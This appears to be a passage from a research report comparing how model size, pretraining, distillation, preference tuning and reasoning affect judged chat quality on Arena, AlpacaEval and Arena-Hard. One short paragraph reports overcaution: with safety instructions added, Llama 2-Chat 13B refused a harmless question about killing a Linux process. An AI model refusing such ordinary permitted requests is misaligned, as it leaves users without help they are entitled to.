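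The 13B model's position between the other two is less certain than the overall gap. In the September table, it is 20 points above the 7B model and 61 below the 70B, while in the mid-2024 fit it is 45 above and 27 below.

Qwen1.5, which has more sizes, was rated 1079 at 7B, 1119 at 14B, 1132 at 32B, 1151 at 72B and 1165 at 110B in the standard fit. The first doubling added 40 points, and the next two steps added 11 and 16 points per doubling. Gains in Alibaba's later Qwen2.5 family slowed similarly above 14B when GPT-4 Turbo judged it on Arena-Hard, so the slowdown isn't limited to model judges.

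Larger models are not always rated higher. Dekoninck and colleagues' method gave Code Llama 34B a rating of 1070 and Code Llama 70B a rating of 1039, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 also graded the smaller model higher in Guanaco, a family tuned with QLoRA, giving 6.53 to the 33B model and 6.41 to the 65B. Arena rated only the 33B, so we can't tell from its votes whether people would have preferred the smaller model too.

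### Why the gap is smaller than GPT-4's

The Arena gap between Llama 2-Chat 7B and 70B is 64 to 81 points, or 0.37 to 0.47 in log-odds. The gap in GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval was 0.92, about twice as large.

Ties can account for much of this. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls every expected score towards 50%. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, visitors chose one of the two answers only 63.9% of the time and otherwise voted "tie" or "both are bad". Suppose they agreed with GPT-4 and gave the 70B model 71% of the decisive votes. If both of the other verdicts count as half, its score would be

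0.639 × 71% + 0.361 × 50% = 63%.

The Arena ratings predict 59% to 61%, so ties could explain roughly two-thirds of the difference. The actual share for this pair may differ from the average. Easier prompts and careless votes could explain the rest, since both bring the result closer to even.

With the average share of ties, an expected score of 60% corresponds to winning about 66% of the votes that weren't ties. The expected scores in the table therefore don't mean that people preferred the smaller model 40% of the time.

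### Open models on Arena in late 2026

Arena's (2026) text leaderboard for 22 November ranks 427 models using 9.2 million votes. It gives a rank for nearly every open model but a score for only a few, so most comparisons between sizes must use ranks.

| Family | Below 7B | 7B to 9B | 12B to 14B | 27B to 32B | 70B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 | 3B: 305 | 304 | – | 246 | – |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 295 | – | 244 | 211 | – |
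| Tülu 3 | – | 351 | – | – | 311 |
| Llama 3.1 | – | 354 | – | – | 300 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 358 | 324 | – | 302 | – |
| Qwen1.5 | 4B: 413 | 391 | 362 | 357 | 341 |
| Llama 2-Chat | – | 411 | 394 | – | 378 |

In all seven families, each larger model ranks above the smaller ones. Code Llama is still an exception, with its 34B model ranked 398th and its 70B model 405th.

Ranks give a rough estimate of point gaps. The model in 15th place had 1,493 points, and Granite 4.1 8B, which by elimination was 294th, had 1,305, an average difference of about 0.7 points per place. At that spacing, Granite 4.2 30B leads the 8B model by roughly 40 points, for an expected score of 56%, and Gemma 3 27B leads the 12B by roughly 20, for 53%. These gaps are estimates because the real spacing varies along the list. Both gaps are close to the 30 points between Gemma 2 9B and 27B two years earlier.

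Granite 4.2 3B and 8B rank next to each other, which is odd because judged quality rises steeply with size below 7B in other families. Without their scores and intervals, it's unclear whether IBM's 3B model is unusually good or its 8B model is unusually weak.

Few recent families cover the range from 7B to 70B. The 31B version of Google's Gemma 4 does well, ranking 84th, and its 26B mixture-of-experts version, with 4B active parameters, ranks 107th. The latest family listed at both 8B and 70B is Tülu 3, from 2024, so the human evidence across the full range comes from older models.

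Votes suggest a further but modest gain beyond 70B. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reproduces Arena ratings from early 2025, when Llama 3.1 405B had 1269 points and Llama 3.3 70B had 1257. This 12-point gap gives the 405B model an expected score of only 52% against the 70B model. However, Llama 3.3 was released later, and its improved tuning may hide part of the effect of size. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Llama 3.1 405B ranks 252nd, Llama 3.3 70B 274th and the older Llama 3.1 70B 300th.

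### The mix of prompts and voters

An Arena rating averages results over whatever prompts visitors type. When Chiang and colleagues sorted 50,000 of these prompts by topic, the topics ranged from role-play and story writing to programming advice. The average gap between model sizes across such a mixture may not hold for any one kind of request.

The gap between sizes clearly depends on the prompt's language. In Dekoninck and colleagues' standard fit, Llama 3 70B led the 8B model by 59 points on English prompts but by 31 on Chinese ones. Qwen1.5 72B led the 7B by 78 points in English and 44 in Chinese, although the Chinese figure is imprecise. Llama 3's gap was also wider on hard prompts (59 points) than overall (48). The overall gap will therefore change with the share of English or hard prompts, even if the models and the voters' tastes stay the same.

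The voters aren't a balanced sample either. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, cast 22% of the votes in their study. Removing them barely changed the trends the team measured, but nobody chose the voters to represent people who use chat models.

### Attention to form

Raters respond to an answer's style as well as its content. In Meta's study, both models answered some factual questions correctly, but the raters still preferred Llama 2-Chat's answers because of their style.

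Dekoninck and colleagues estimated the size of such effects. Their method adds terms to each model's rating for features of the answer. Each feature has one coefficient for all models, so the fit can estimate how voters respond to a longer answer regardless of which model wrote it. The next table gives the average effect of each feature on a comparison, in rating points. The model-judge column comes from WildBench, a separate benchmark.

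| Feature of the answer | Human voters | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | +41 | +48 |
| Easier to read | +11 | −4 |
| More positive in tone | +8 | 0 |
| More formal | −15 | −4 |
| Favoured position on the screen or in the prompt | +3 | +38 |

The typical effect of length on human votes, 41 points, is larger than the gap between Gemma 2 9B and 27B. Length would widen that gap only if the larger model tended to write longer answers, so this comparison doesn't show that length produced it. The regression also can't separate a preference for length itself from a preference for the extra information that a longer answer may contain. People were almost indifferent to an answer's position, which is one advantage they have over model judges.

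### Uneven sampling and private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's choice of which models to compare and developers' choice of which models to enter both distort the rankings. The site showed closed models to voters more often than open ones, and some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

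Uneven sampling mainly affects precision. A model with fewer votes has a wider confidence interval. In the mid-2024 ratings, the interval was about 6 points either way for Qwen1.5-7B and about 2 for Llama 3 8B.

Choosing the best of many private results biases the rating upward. If 27 variants were exactly equal in quality and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating would be expected to exceed the variant's true strength by about 10 points through luck alone. A developer that selected its 70B model this way but entered its 8B model only once would add those 10 points to the apparent effect of size. If the variants also differ in style, selection will favour the style voters like.

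In April 2025 the site's operators responded to a dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Meta had entered a version it had customised to appeal to voters, and the operators said Meta should have made this clear. They released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for inspection, promised to add the publicly available version, and tightened their rules. These steps make it easier to check that a rated model is the one people can download, but they don't remove the advantage of testing many versions privately and picking the best. In November 2026 the public version was in 260th place, below the older Llama 3.1 405B.

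### Rising standards

Voters may also change. Chen and colleagues used a log of about 1.8 million votes to test whether changes in the voters explained the steady rise in "both are bad" votes.

Harder prompts explain little of the rise in "both are bad" votes. Controlling for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length reduced it only from 1.71 to 1.57 percentage points a month. Among about 24,500 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the same person's rate of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. New voters' first votes on the same pair of models were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they joined, so experience on the site can't be the whole cause.

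The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties stayed level. If the rating formula gives half credit for both ties and "both are bad" votes, this shift will narrow the rating gap between sizes even if voters haven't changed their minds about which model is better. For example, a model that wins two-thirds of decisive votes leads by about 83 points if 70% of votes are decisive, but by about 71 if 60% are. Counting ties hardly affects the order of the models, since ratings that ignored ties had a correlation of 0.999 with those that included them.

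Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge each answer against the best they have come to expect. People had good reason to expect more over time, because the average rating of the models in Arena's comparisons rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, more than three times the gap between Llama 2-Chat 7B and 70B.

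## Why do some smaller models beat larger ones?

How well a chat model answers depends on several things besides parameter count, and developers have improved these quickly. Two 9B models can differ more in judged quality than a 7B and a 70B model from the same family, and newer 8B to 32B models often match or beat older 70B models. Better pretraining data, distillation, preference tuning and reasoning before answering all contribute, though it is hard to measure how much each adds.

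### How far models of one size differ

Lushtaku and colleagues compared eight small open models, with Gemma-4-31B as the judge. On AlpacaEval the reference model was GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Developer | AlpacaEval (95% interval) | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench | Estimated Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | Alibaba | 78% (75–80) | 81% | 85% | 1103 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 54% (51–58) | 53% | 71% | 886 |
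| Olmo-3-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 44% (41–47) | 51% | 63% | 854 |
| SmolLM3-3B, thinking | Hugging Face | 28% (25–31) | 24% | 37% | 643 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global 3.35B | Cohere Labs | 15% (13–18) | 20% | 32% | 600 |
| Apertus-8B | Swiss AI Initiative | 9% (7–11) | 13% | 17% | 586 |
| EuroLLM-9B | European research consortium | 9% (7–10) | 7% | 18% | 499 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | European research consortium | 1% (1–2) | 1% | 3% | 357 |

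Five of these models have 7B to 9B parameters, and their AlpacaEval win rates range from 9% for EuroLLM-9B to 78% for Qwen3.5-9B. That gap is 3.58 in log-odds, which predicts that Qwen3.5-9B would win 97% of direct comparisons between the two. The largest gap between models of about 7B and 70B in the same family was 1.38, in Qwen2.5. At Qwen2.5's rate of 0.41 per doubling of parameters, EuroLLM-9B would need almost nine doublings, or nearly four trillion parameters, to match Qwen3.5-9B. This extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes tested in any family and mixes two benchmarks, so it is only a rough guide to how large the difference is.

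The estimated ratings support the result. Lushtaku and colleagues calculated each model's rating from 1,000 judged comparisons against many different opponents. In a test on 20 models, this method had an average error of 54 points. EuroLLM-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are 604 points apart, which again predicts a 97% win rate for the higher-rated model.

Even a threefold difference in size can matter less than other differences between models. SmolLM3-3B would win about 80% of direct comparisons with EuroLLM-9B or Apertus-8B. EuroLLM's models can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, so Lushtaku and colleagues had to shorten some prompts. They report this problem for MT-Bench and the translated prompts, but not for AlpacaEval. EuroLLM and Apertus are meant to cover many languages, yet both scored 2% in Polish, compared with 41% for Qwen3.5-9B.

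### From Mistral 7B to Qwen3-32B

In an early example from 2023, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B scored higher than Llama 2-Chat 13B on two public comparison sites. Jiang and colleagues report a vote on LLM Boxing, where visitors chose between answers from two unnamed models. By 6 October, visitors had preferred Mistral 7B's answer 5,020 times and Llama 2-Chat 13B's 4,143 times, a win rate of 55% for the smaller model. On Chatbot Arena, Mistral 7B had a rating of 1031 and Llama 2-Chat 13B had 1012, which predicts a 53% win rate for Mistral 7B. The 70B version of Llama 2-Chat had an Arena rating about 30 to 40 points higher than Mistral 7B's that autumn.

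By 2025, a newer model could overcome a larger size disadvantage. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B scored 92.8% on Arena-Hard v0.1, while Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven months earlier, scored 81.2%. Based on those scores, the 32B model would win 75% of direct comparisons. Qwen2.5 also had a 32B model, which scored 74.5%, so the effect of size can be separated from that of model generation. Going from 32B to 72B within Qwen2.5 added 0.39 in log-odds, while going from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at 32B added 1.48, almost four times as much.

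Qwen2.5-72B kept a small lead over the smaller Qwen3-32B on some knowledge tests. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, it scored 86.8% and Qwen3-32B scored 85.7%, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap between two models whose developers published their training data as well as their weights. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Olmo 3.1 32B Think had a length-controlled win rate of 69.1%, and Apertus 70B had 19.9%. Models of 27B to 32B in the same comparison ranged from 26.2% to 81.9%. The highest figure, for Qwen2.5 32B, is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% that Lambert and colleagues measured for the 72B version, but without it the range would still reach 80.9%.

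Smaller models sometimes outrank larger ones in human voting too. On Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, Gemma 3 12B ranks above both Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### More and better pretraining data

The best way to isolate the effect of pretraining is to compare base models of about the same size, before any chat tuning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* tests three such models under the same conditions.

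| Base model | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 55.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.9% | 89.8% | 60.8% |

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion more with a higher share of science, code and reasoning. It reports that Qwen3 base models of 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B perform about as well as Qwen2.5 base models of 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, respectively. Better pretraining therefore improved performance roughly as much as doubling the number of parameters would have.

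That equivalence allows a rough estimate of how much pretraining contributed to judged quality. On Arena-Hard v0.1, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off leads Qwen2.5-7B by 1.28 in log-odds, while moving from 7B to 14B within Qwen2.5 added 0.69. If Qwen3's 8B base model is equivalent to Qwen2.5's 14B, pretraining accounts for slightly more than half of the gap and later training for the rest. The estimate assumes that base models with equal benchmark scores would make equally good chat models.

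Mistral 7B's success also seems to come mainly from its base model. Jiang and colleagues tuned the chat version on public instruction data and describe it as a simple demonstration, while Meta had put Llama 2-Chat through extensive preference tuning. Mistral's base model scored 52.2% on GSM8K, compared with 34.3% for the Llama 2 13B base model. Jiang and colleagues don't say how much data they trained the base model on, so its advantage could come from more text, better text or both.

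The number of training tokens only partly explains differences in win rate. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3-32B, but its thinking version came close on AlpacaEval 2.0, with 69.1% to Qwen3's 75.6%. The quality of its data probably helped, though the two models were also tuned differently.

### Distillation from stronger models

Alibaba distilled its Qwen3 models of 14B parameters and below from larger ones in two phases. Each small model first trained on answers written by a larger model. It then wrote its own answers, and training adjusted its next-token probabilities to match those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, so it could learn from its own mistakes.

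Distilling a model without changing its size separates this effect from parameter count. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) applied several versions of the second phase to finished Qwen3 models. All of them substantially improved the models' results in mathematics, code and science when thinking was off. But these tests have checkable answers, so they don't show how much a judge's preferences would change.

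Distillation can also give a model a lower judged score than ordinary tuning would. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 32B base model on outputs from its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored 94.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while Alibaba's chat version of the same base scored 84.6%. But on Arena-Hard, the distilled model scored 60.8% and Alibaba's version scored 74.5%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3% on Arena-Hard, so distillation did not fully transfer its skill at general requests.

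Distillation and pretraining have also become harder to tell apart. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's pretraining, so even the base models were trained partly on the output of earlier models.

### Preference tuning

The evidence on preference tuning is more direct because developers have tested the same model before and after it. On AlpacaEval, an extra stage of training with DPO raised Tülu 2 7B's score almost to that of the 70B version without DPO.

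Tuning a smaller model with DPO helps it beat a larger one only when the larger model lacks similar tuning. Once the 70B model was also tuned with DPO, it was again well ahead of the 7B model.

The instructions in a system prompt can also change a model's score, even though its weights stay the same. When Jiang and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the safety instructions that Meta recommended for Llama 2, its MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 to 6.38, below Llama 2-Chat 13B's published score of 6.65. Such instructions can make a model lose votes because it refuses harmless questions. Asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, Llama 2-Chat 13B refused with the instructions and answered correctly without them.

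### Reasoning before answering

Olmo-3-7B-Think won 54% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, and Olmo-3-7B won 44%. The gap, 0.40 in log-odds, is about as large as the gain from one doubling in size in Qwen2.5 above 7B. The thinking model had almost no advantage on Arena-Hard v0.1, where it scored 53% and Olmo-3-7B scored 51%. The Allen Institute trained both models from the same base but on different data, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

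Qwen3 allows a better comparison because each model can answer with or without thinking, using the same weights. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), turning thinking off puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer, and the model has learned to reply directly after it. The next table gives the Arena-Hard v0.1 results for both modes.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (log-odds) |
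|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.5% | 8.5% | +0.29 |
| 1.7B | 36.9% | 43.1% | +0.26 |
| 4B | 66.2% | 76.6% | +0.51 |
| 8B | 79.6% | 85.8% | +0.44 |
| 14B | 86.3% | 91.7% | +0.56 |
| 32B | 92.8% | 93.8% | +0.16 |
| 235B-A22B | 96.1% | 95.6% | −0.13 |

From 4B to 14B, thinking raised scores slightly less than moving to the next size up did. The 8B model with thinking scored 85.8%, for example, compared with 86.3% for the 14B model without it. The benefit was small or absent in the two largest models, which had little room left to improve. Thinking also raised the 8B model's score on Creative Writing v3 from 64.5 to 75.0.

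The benefit of thinking may partly reflect how Alibaba trained the non-thinking mode. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* describes Qwen3's abilities without thinking as relatively weak, and extra training improved them. Thinking also requires the model to generate many more tokens. Lushtaku and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning per answer, and Qwen3.5-9B reached that limit on 10.7% of prompts.

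Qwen3.5-9B was tested only with thinking on. If thinking added 0.45 in log-odds, as it did for Qwen3 models of similar size, the model would score about 69% without it, still far above the other models in the study's table.

### How fast quality per parameter has risen

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to combine all improvements in pretraining into one number, which they call capability density. It is the size a standard reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the model's actual size:

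density = effective size / actual size.

A 9B model that performs as well as a 27B reference model has a density of 3. To estimate effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models of 0.005B to 0.8B on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, meaning how poorly it predicted the correct answers to test questions, and fitted the formula

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants estimated from the data. A second, S-shaped curve links loss to benchmark scores. Working backwards through both curves turns any model's score into the size of a reference model trained on one trillion tokens.

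One study measured the density of 29 open base models, using MMLU and four tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. Density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's performance, divided by the model's actual parameter count. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives an updated figure of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, a new 7B model would match an existing 70B model in just under a year.

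Xiao and colleagues credit the rise mainly to more and better training data. They also examined models that developers had made by shrinking a larger one, either through distillation or by removing weights. All of these except Gemma 2 9B had a lower density than the original. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have trained on material resembling the tests, which would inflate the trend.

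Qwen's base models improved more slowly. The equivalence between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 implies a doubling every six to nine months. Xiao and colleagues track the best model available at each date, so a single company's progress could well be slower. Judged quality rose faster than either rate, since Qwen3-8B scored almost as high on Arena-Hard as Qwen2.5-72B had seven months earlier. Chat tuning, which the densing law leaves out, probably explains much of that difference.

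Factual knowledge per parameter has not grown in the same way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity, such as the year a university opened. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The densing law predicts 1.29 points. By contrast, scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 points a month.

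Li argues that a model can learn more efficient ways to reason but has to store each obscure fact separately, which takes up parameters. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. Mistral 7B performed like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning and comprehension, but like one only 1.9 times its size on knowledge.

Li's result is better understood as a limit on what the densing law covers, though Li presents it as a refutation. Xiao and colleagues tested mostly reasoning and coding and looked at the best models instead of the average. For chat models, Li's result suggests small models will catch up more slowly on questions about obscure facts than on other requests.

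### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models complicate any comparison by size. Many of their layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5B parameters in total but uses only 3.3B for each token, because it activates 8 of its 128 experts.

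This model counts as a 3B model if computation matters more than memory, and as a 30B model if memory matters more. Its judged quality falls in between. Interpolating between the dense Qwen3 models' Arena-Hard scores puts it level with a dense model of about 17B with thinking off and about 13B with thinking on.

For factual knowledge, a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count matters more than its active parameter count, the number it uses for each token. Among 41 such models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy and active parameters explained 41%. This is probably because the model stores facts across all its experts, including those it doesn't use for a particular token.

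The same ambiguity affects Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the largest model in the series that Lushtaku and colleagues tested. It has more total parameters than the dense 27B model, but its active parameter count is among the smallest in the series. If it scored below the 27B model, that would not show that larger models are worse, because it does far less computation per token than the 27B model.

### What comparisons across families can show

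Comparing two models from different families can show which one a judge prefers, which is enough for someone choosing between them, but not how much size contributed, because the data, tuning and reasoning mode usually differ as well. In the table of eight models, the apparent effect of size depends heavily on which pair one picks. From SmolLM3-3B to EuroLLM-9B, each doubling in size appears to lower the log-odds by 0.86. From EuroLLM-1.7B to Qwen3.5-9B, each doubling appears to raise them by about 2.4, several times the gain within any family above 7B.

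Comparing many model families at once shows the effect of size only if size matters more than the other differences between them. It does for factual recall, where parameter count alone explained 91% of the variation in accuracy across Li's 93 models from 19 developers. On GPQA Diamond, it explained only 52% across 30 models. Judged quality is probably closer to GPQA Diamond in this respect, given how much the five models of 7B to 9B differ. Newer models in Li's sample also tended to be larger, so a simple trend across families would attribute some of the gains from better training to size.

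## What does a win rate against a fixed reference model measure?

A win rate against a fixed reference measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to one stored set of answers from another model. It isn't a general measure of quality. Differences in win rate between models shrink as the rates approach 0% or 100%, and changing the reference can reverse the order of two models. Using the strongest available model as the reference tends to give the least accurate rankings.

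### Compression near 0% and 100%

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate p changes with the difference in strength s between a model and the reference at the rate

dp/ds = p(1 − p).

If the win rate p is a logistic function of the difference in quality, its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0475 at 95%. One percentage point therefore represents about five times as large a difference in quality at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as large at 99%.

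The next table applies this to a 7B and a 70B model whose strengths imply that the 70B model would win 75% of direct comparisons. Only the reference changes from row to row.

| Reference | 7B win rate | 70B win rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far stronger than both | 2% | 5.8% | 3.8 |
| Stronger than both | 10% | 25% | 15.0 |
| Midway between them | 36.6% | 63.4% | 26.8 |
| Equal to the 7B model | 50% | 75% | 25.0 |
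| Weaker than both | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| Far weaker than both | 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 |

Good models all score near 100% against a weak reference, and poor models all score near 0% against a strong one, which makes them hard to tell apart. For example, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results in which Vicuna-13B scored 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the reference. Its lead over Alpaca-7B was 4 points, compared with 44 on the original AlpacaEval.

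Converting to log-odds corrects for only part of this. The gap between Vicuna and Alpaca is 1.89 in log-odds on the first version and 0.99 on the second. The judge also changed between versions, so the change of reference may not account for all of the remaining difference.

Win rates near 0% or 100% also depend on few prompts. A model that scores 95% on AlpacaEval loses on about 40 of the 805 prompts. Two such models can receive different verdicts on at most about 80 prompts, and the other 725 or so don't help distinguish them.

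### The same models against three references

Xwin-LM is a family of chat models built on Llama 2 and released in September 2023. Its documentation, Xwin-LM (2023), gives AlpacaEval results for the same models against three reference models. The last column below is the win rate against GPT-4 that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the first column of results.

| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 | Predicted against GPT-4 |
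|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM-70B | 95.57% | 87.50% | 60.61% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 95.28% | 84.66% | 50.00% | 50% |
| WizardLM-70B | 92.91% | 80.19% | 46.70% | 39% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 92.66% | 81.97% | 51.19% | 38% |
| Xwin-LM-13B | 91.76% | 81.79% | 55.30% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | 89.37% | 50.00% | 16.60% | 29% |
| WizardLM-13B | 89.17% | 75.75% | 41.91% | 29% |
| Xwin-LM-7B | 87.35% | 76.40% | 47.57% | 25% |
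| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 81.09% | 64.22% | 30.92% | 18% |

Whether Llama-2-70B-Chat or Xwin-LM-13B ranks higher depends on the reference model. Llama-2-70B-Chat's win rate is 0.9 points higher against text-davinci-003, a difference of about seven prompts. The two are level against ChatGPT, and Llama-2-70B-Chat is 4.1 points lower against GPT-4, a difference of about 33 prompts.

Llama-2-70B-Chat's odds of beating text-davinci-003 are 92.66 to 7.34, or 12.6 to 1, and GPT-4's are 95.28 to 4.72, or 20.2 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives Llama-2-70B-Chat's predicted odds of beating GPT-4, 0.625 to 1, which is a win rate of 38%. The measured win rate was 51%.

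The other predictions are also poor. Every model except ChatGPT did better against GPT-4 than predicted, by 7 to 22 points, while ChatGPT did 13 points worse. The contrast is sharpest between ChatGPT and a second version of Xwin-LM-7B, released in October 2023. Against text-davinci-003 they scored almost the same, 89.37% for ChatGPT and 89.31% for Xwin-LM-7B, but against GPT-4 ChatGPT scored 16.60% and Xwin-LM-7B scored 59.83%.

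The second version of Xwin-LM-13B raised the model's win rate from 91.76% to 93.22% against text-davinci-003, and from 55.30% to 70.36% against GPT-4. The same gain in log-odds that produced 1.5 points near 92% would produce about 5 points near 55%. Compression of win rates near 100% therefore accounts for about a third of the 15-point rise, and the rest has another cause.

### Why the prediction fails

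Sampling error isn't enough to explain the failed predictions. Every prediction depends on GPT-4's win rate against text-davinci-003, which has a standard error of 0.7 points according to *AlpacaEval*. Lowering that win rate by two standard errors would raise the predictions for Llama-2-70B-Chat, Xwin-LM-13B and Xwin-LM-7B to 45%, 42% and 31%, still below their measured win rates of 51%, 55% and 48%.

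Random mistakes by the judge don't explain the disagreement, because correcting for them would make it larger. If the judge picked the wrong answer in 2% of comparisons, the corrected prediction for Llama-2-70B-Chat would be about 33% instead of 38%. A preference by the judge for its own answers doesn't explain it either, because AlpacaEval's judge at the time was GPT-4, and such a preference should have made the other models do worse against GPT-4 than predicted.

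A single number probably can't capture a model's strength. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that log-odds add up, so if A's log-odds of beating B are 1 and B's log-odds of beating C are 2, A's log-odds of beating C must be 3. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that this assumption can fail even when the players have a clear order.

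In a case of the kind Bertrand and colleagues describe, player 1 beats both other players 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best of the three, since it beats each of the others more often than not. If the log-odds of player 1 beating player 2 and of player 2 beating player 3 added up, player 1 would beat player 3 about 96% of the time instead of 55%. When all pairs play equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks players by total wins, so it puts player 2 first. Measuring players 1 and 2 only against player 3 gives the same wrong order, with player 2 at 95% and player 1 at 55%. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers instead of one, which predicted results better in several real games, including chess.

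Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a different curve wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose each model has a single strength, and each comparison adds the same kind of random noise. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity. Xwin-LM-13B beat GPT-4 in 55% of comparisons and GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 in 95.3%, so Xwin-LM-13B would have to beat text-davinci-003 at least 95.3% of the time, but it did so only 91.8% of the time. Llama-2-13B-Chat also violates this condition, since it beat ChatGPT in 64% of comparisons but scored eight points lower than ChatGPT against text-davinci-003.

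*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of the same rule in every language model and dataset it tested, including a dataset of moral dilemmas. A single ordering with random noise could not explain these violations. The paper tested models' choices in general, not their verdicts on chat answers, but its results suggest that inconsistent preferences have a structure that averaging won't remove.

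Part of that structure can come from the mix of prompts. In the invented example below, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each half of a prompt set. A chat model is very good at the first half and weaker at the second, while a strong reference is about equally good at both.

| Comparison | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model against weak reference | 99% | 87% | 93% |
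| Strong reference against weak reference | 95% | 96% | 95.5% |
| Chat model against strong reference | 84% | 22% | 53% |

The chat model's true win rate against the strong reference is 53%, but someone who knew only the averages against the weak reference would predict 38%. These numbers nearly match the real ones for Llama-2-70B-Chat, although that doesn't prove its results arose in this way.

What a win rate measures also depends on how strong the reference is. An answer loses to text-davinci-003 mainly when it has a serious flaw, so a win rate against that reference largely measures how often a model avoids serious failures. To beat GPT-4, a model has to give an answer that the judge prefers to one that is already good. ChatGPT's results are consistent with this, since it rarely lost to text-davinci-003 and rarely beat GPT-4.

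Two examples in Xwin-LM's documentation illustrate how an answer can beat GPT-4's. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, GPT-4 gave the word in one sentence. The Xwin-LM model also explained when to use it, where it comes from and how to pronounce it. A judge that favors fuller answers might prefer the second, but both answers could beat a weak reference, in which case the extra detail wouldn't affect the win rate. In the other example, the answers differ in substance. Someone puts a plate on top of an apple in the kitchen and then carries the plate to the dining room. GPT-4 placed the apple in the dining room, while the Xwin-LM model correctly left it in the kitchen. The developers chose both examples, so they don't show which kind of advantage was more common.

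### How the reference changes the gap between sizes

The Xwin-LM results include three model families with more than one size. The next table compares the smallest and largest models listed in each family. It gives the gap between their win rates in percentage points and in log-odds, and the predicted win rate of the larger model against the smaller one.

| Models compared | Against text-davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
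|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM, 7B and 70B | 8.2 points; 1.14; 76% | 11.1 points; 0.77; 68% | 13.0 points; 0.53; 63% |
| Llama-2-Chat, 13B and 70B | 11.6 points; 1.08; 75% | 17.8 points; 0.93; 72% | 20.3 points; 0.85; 70% |
| WizardLM, 13B and 70B | 3.7 points; 0.46; 61% | 4.4 points; 0.26; 56% | 4.8 points; 0.19; 55% |

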